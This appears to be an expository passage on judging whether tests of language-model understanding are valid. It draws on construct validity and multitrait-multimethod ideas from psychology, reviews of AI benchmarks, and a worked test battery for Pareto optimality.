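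Researchers also need behaviour to interpret internal evidence. A direction in a network's activity is only a list of numbers. Researchers call one direction "mine" because it matches the ownership of discs in real games, and another "impossible" because it matches the labels people gave to sentences. To test whether the network uses a direction, they change it and observe how the network behaves.

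Researchers could mislabel what they find inside the haiku network. Suppose they train a probe using only 5-7-5 and 5-8-5 poems and find a direction that separates the two perfectly. They name it "haiku", but it actually represents "17 syllables in total". When they push the activity along this direction, the network accepts poems it had rejected, and when they push the other way, it rejects poems it had accepted. The label is wrong even though the network has behaved correctly, the information is readable, and changing it has the predicted effect. The researchers won't discover the mistake until someone tries a 4-9-4 poem, which has 17 syllables but isn't a haiku.

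## How should several tests be combined and read?

The researchers who mislabelled a direction in the haiku network had run several checks, but all of them used the same two kinds of poem. More checks help only if they distinguish the concept from the alternatives. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have no correct value to compare a score with and have to judge a test by how its results fit with everything else they know.

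### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to combine and read several tests. It uses "construct" to mean an attribute that we suppose people have and expect to affect their test results. Anxiety and understanding of a concept are both constructs. Construct validity becomes important when no single observation can settle whether someone has the attribute.

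In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is high when people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence, but someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with rival explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at the news too.

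In further studies, the scores correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45), with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern well, whereas ambition doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different things, because a rival explanation is unlikely to fit all the results.

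When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty. Suppose a language model defines "haiku" correctly and then fails to recognise one. The recognition test may have been unfair, or we may have been wrong to assume that a system that can define a concept can also use it.

Cronbach and Meehl doubt that a single number can usually express construct validity, but they show how to set rough limits on it. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores (0.40²) is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that needs some creativity, we can tentatively say that at least 36% of the variation (0.60²) reflects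 creativity. The tentative estimate of creativity's share is therefore wide, from 36% to 84%.

They also argue that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A score can support one conclusion but not another. For example, higher scores after coaching are evidence of greater ability only if the pupils' schoolwork also improves.

### Separating the concept from the method

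Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test combines a trait with a method. A pupil's score on a multiple-choice exam about Pareto optimality depends partly on her grasp of the concept and partly on her skill at multiple-choice questions. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and see which tests agree.

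The real figures in the next table come from one of their examples, which tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with verbal and pictorial questions. The invented figures show a more encouraging result.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Invented correlation | Real correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical facts, verbal and pictorial | Subject | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Electrical facts, verbal and pictorial | Subject | 0.75 | 0.51 |
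| Verbal questions, mechanical and electrical | Method | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Pictorial questions, mechanical and electrical | Method | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Verbal mechanical and pictorial electrical | Neither | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Verbal electrical and pictorial mechanical | Neither | 0.25 | 0.45 |

*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same thing correlate even when they use different methods, so the first two correlations should be high. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different things correlate less, so the other four should be lower. The invented results meet both conditions. In the real results, tests of the same subject correlate more than tests that share neither subject nor method, but slightly less than tests that share only a method.

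The real tests also agree quite well when they share neither subject nor method. This may be because people who had worked in a factory had learned both kinds of fact, or because all the questions were multiple choice and some people were better at taking such tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude that telling these explanations apart would require adding more distinct methods and subjects.

A single correlation can be misleading. In another of their examples, people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64 when researchers measured both by interview, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But when the researchers measured one by interview and the other with a checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08.

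Psychologists themselves often neglect these checks. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Statisticians have developed more elaborate versions of Campbell and Fiske's method, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these sometimes fail to produce a solution and can blur the distinction between trait and method.

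### How benchmark designers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

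The last figure matters because small differences in score can easily be due to chance. Suppose two models each answer a different random sample of 100 questions, and one gets 80 right and the other 85. Chance differences between two such samples are typically about 5 percentage points, so this result is weak evidence that the second model is better.

The review makes eight recommendations for test designers. They should define what they are measuring, and test any separate parts of it separately. They should remove unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format, or measure their effect. The questions should represent the whole range of cases. Reused exams may not do this. For example, examiners choose easy numbers for an exam without calculators, so success on it may not carry over to harder arithmetic. Designers who reuse old questions should explain the drawbacks. All designers should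 check for contamination and hold back some questions. They should also report uncertainty, study the models' mistakes, and explain why the score supports their conclusion.

Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic.

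The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Applying its categories also required judgement, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its designers offered no evidence for it, so the 53.4% measures how often designers made a case for validity, not how many benchmarks are valid.

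### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's idea to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark, for example as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias", based on its designers' description. They left out four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four on which answer formats had distorted the rankings. They then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

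Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked models similarly, but often no more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. For example, a model's rank on a knowledge benchmark often predicted its rank on a reasoning benchmark as well as it predicted its rank on another knowledge benchmark. Summarisation was an exception. Safety benchmarks, such as those for bias or for refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly even when they had the same label.

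When the researchers sorted the benchmarks into three formats, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When they only separated benchmarks marked by a language model from the rest, sharing a label no longer predicted greater agreement. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

These results have at least three possible explanations, and each fits some of the evidence better than the others do. The first is that some of the tests are poor. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with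 their results on other bias benchmarks.

Vague labels may explain some of the disagreement between safety benchmarks. Designers can mean different things by "bias", and two good tests of different things needn't agree. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat low agreement as proof that the tests are badly made.

General ability is a more natural explanation for why capability benchmarks with different labels agree, since some models are better than others at nearly everything. Suppose researchers give mathematics and history tests to children aged 6 to 16. Older children will usually do better on both. If each score correlates at 0.9 with age and the two have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), even though mathematics and history are different subjects.

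The comparison shows that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is often poor evidence of anything more specific than general ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability, so we can't conclude from their comparison that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models.

### Separating abilities from size

With the children, researchers could compare pupils of the same age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to do something similar for language models, using their size in place of age. The starting point is a *latent factor model*, which treats each benchmark score as the product of a few hidden abilities:

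score = weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ + … + error

A statistical program estimates the weights and abilities from many models' scores. If several mathematics benchmarks depend heavily on one ability and the history benchmarks don't, this is evidence that the mathematics benchmarks measure something in common. The error term accounts for the quirks of a single benchmark, such as confusing instructions.

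Earlier researchers had used this method on language models and found one dominant ability. Kearns describes a study of 591 models in which a single factor affected every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns suspected that factors like this mostly reflected model size (the number of adjustable weights), and proposed a version of the method in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores.

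Kearns tested this version on the results of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, from detecting sarcasm to following logical arguments. It fitted the data better than an ordinary latent factor model, by measures that penalise needless complexity. The dominant factor also disappeared. Its estimates of ability predicted scores on new kinds of task better than those from a rival method based on model size.

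This supports the idea that size produces much of the agreement between benchmarks, but probably not all of it. In the study of 591 models, size explained only 25% of the variation in the dominant factor, so other factors, such as better training data, may also raise a model's scores across benchmarks. The method is also hard to apply to many leading commercial models because their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

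Correlations across models don't show whether any particular model understands a concept. If every model understood haiku perfectly, the small remaining differences in their scores would be accidental, and two excellent tests of haiku would hardly correlate. To judge one system, we need to compare its answers with one another.

### When subtests don't predict success

In *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) made such a comparison for six models that can process video. In one set of 2,110 videos, an object such as a cone moves towards a goal, and the model must predict whether it will get there. For each video, the researchers also asked five simpler questions. Three tested whether the model had noticed the moving object, the goal and anything that might affect the movement, such as a hole in a wall. The other two tested its grasp of motion and spatial relations.

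A model that relies on this information should predict better on the videos where it answered the simpler questions correctly. The table shows the results for the two questions about motion and spatial relations.

| Model | Correct predictions after passing both | Correct predictions after failing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 54.4% |
| o1 | 60.1% | 48.6% |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 58.0% | 49.2% |
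| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| InternVL-4B | 47.8% | 48.9% |

For most of the models, passing made little difference or went with slightly worse predictions. The three questions about noticing things never made a difference of more than 4 points. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that the models often succeed through shortcuts.

The evidence for shortcuts is weaker than this suggests. Most of the models were right only about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so many of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that guessed every time would also show no gap. Passing did go with clearly better predictions for o1 and VideoLLaVA-7B, although the researchers give no margins of error. The models are also old now.

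The same method would reveal more about a model that makes good predictions. If the model were right 95% of the time whether or not it had detected the hole in the wall, it would have to be using some other information.

### A set of tests for Pareto optimality

Suppose an economist wants to test whether a language model understands Pareto optimality. She starts with three outcomes, written with Ann's share first and Ben's second: (3,3), (5,1) and (2,2). Only (2,2) is not Pareto optimal, because both people would gain from moving to (3,3). The outcome (5,1) is unequal but still optimal, because either alternative would leave Ann with less.

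Before asking the model anything, she works out what it would say if it used various wrong rules.

| Rule for calling an outcome Pareto optimal | (3,3) | (5,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can gain unless someone else loses (correct) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shares are equal | Yes | No | Yes |
| The worse-off person gets as much as possible | Yes | No | No |
| The total is as high as possible | Yes | Yes | No |
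| No alternative gives everyone more | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rules get all three outcomes right, so she needs another question. She chooses (3,3), (4,1), (2,2) and (4,0). The first two are optimal. A model that accepts only the highest total will wrongly reject (4,1). A model that rejects an outcome only if everyone could gain will wrongly accept (4,0), because moving to (4,1) helps Ben but leaves Ann with the same amount.

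She then writes down all the tests and what result in each would count against understanding, so she can't explain away a failure afterwards. The tests use the original three outcomes unless the table lists different ones.

| Test | Example | Shortcut it excludes | What would count against understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Define the term, then correct the definition "no change would make everyone better off" | Vaguely associating the term with fairness or efficiency | It requires equal shares or the highest total, or accepts the faulty definition |
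| Classification | Sort the three outcomes, then the four | The wrong rules listed above | Its answers repeatedly fit one of those rules |
| Construction | Invent three outcomes of which exactly two are optimal, with different totals | Picking the likeliest answer from a list | Its examples repeatedly break its own definition, even after it has checked them |
| Editing | Remove one outcome so that (2,2) becomes optimal | Judging each outcome by itself | It removes (5,1), or says that no removal would work |
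| Changed wording | The numbers are now hours of housework, which both people want to avoid | Remembering the answer, or assuming that larger numbers are better | It still rejects (2,2) |
| Expert questioning | Ask whether anyone would lose if (2,2) changed to (5,1), then question the answer | Reciting a prepared explanation | It says that nobody loses, or can't reconcile its answer with its definition |
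| Analogy | Compare three laptops with these scores for speed and battery life | Tying the concept to people sharing goods | It can't say what corresponds to Ann and Ben, or rejects the (5,1) laptop as unbalanced |

The answer to the editing question is to remove (3,3). The only alternative to (2,2) is then (5,1), which would leave Ben worse off, so (2,2) becomes optimal. A model that looks for the highest total would reject this edit, because (5,1) still has a higher total than (2,2).

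When the numbers are hours of housework, (2,2) is optimal and (3,3) is not, because moving from (3,3) to (2,2) saves both people an hour. The economist should also make a change that doesn't matter, such as renaming Ann and Ben, to check that the model's answers stay the same.

The expert's question tests for a common confusion. Ben would lose by moving from (2,2) to (5,1), even though (5,1) is optimal and (2,2) isn't. If the model's answer is correct, the economist can ask why (2,2) isn't optimal. The explanation should cite (3,3), not (5,1).

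In the laptop analogy, speed and battery life correspond to Ann and Ben. A buyer who cares about both has no reason to choose the (2,2) laptop, since another is better on both. Engineers often make comparisons like this, so a subject picked at random would make a stronger test.

Each test needs several versions with different numbers. A model that guessed would sort all three outcomes correctly one time in eight, but would get four such questions in a row right only one time in 4,096. The economist should also give the tests to students who know the concept, for comparison.

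Following Campbell and Fiske, she can also use the same outcomes and formats to test a second concept, such as "highest total". If the model classifies outcomes well for both concepts but constructs poor examples of both, it probably has trouble with construction. If it constructs good examples of "highest total" but not of "Pareto optimal", the format is a less likely explanation for the failure, although the extra comparisons needed to check Pareto optimality could also explain it.

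Averaging the seven results would hide such differences. A model that passes every version of six tests but always fails the housework question averages about 86%, and so does a model that gets 14% of the questions wrong on every test. The economist should therefore report each test's result separately, along with the model's mistakes.
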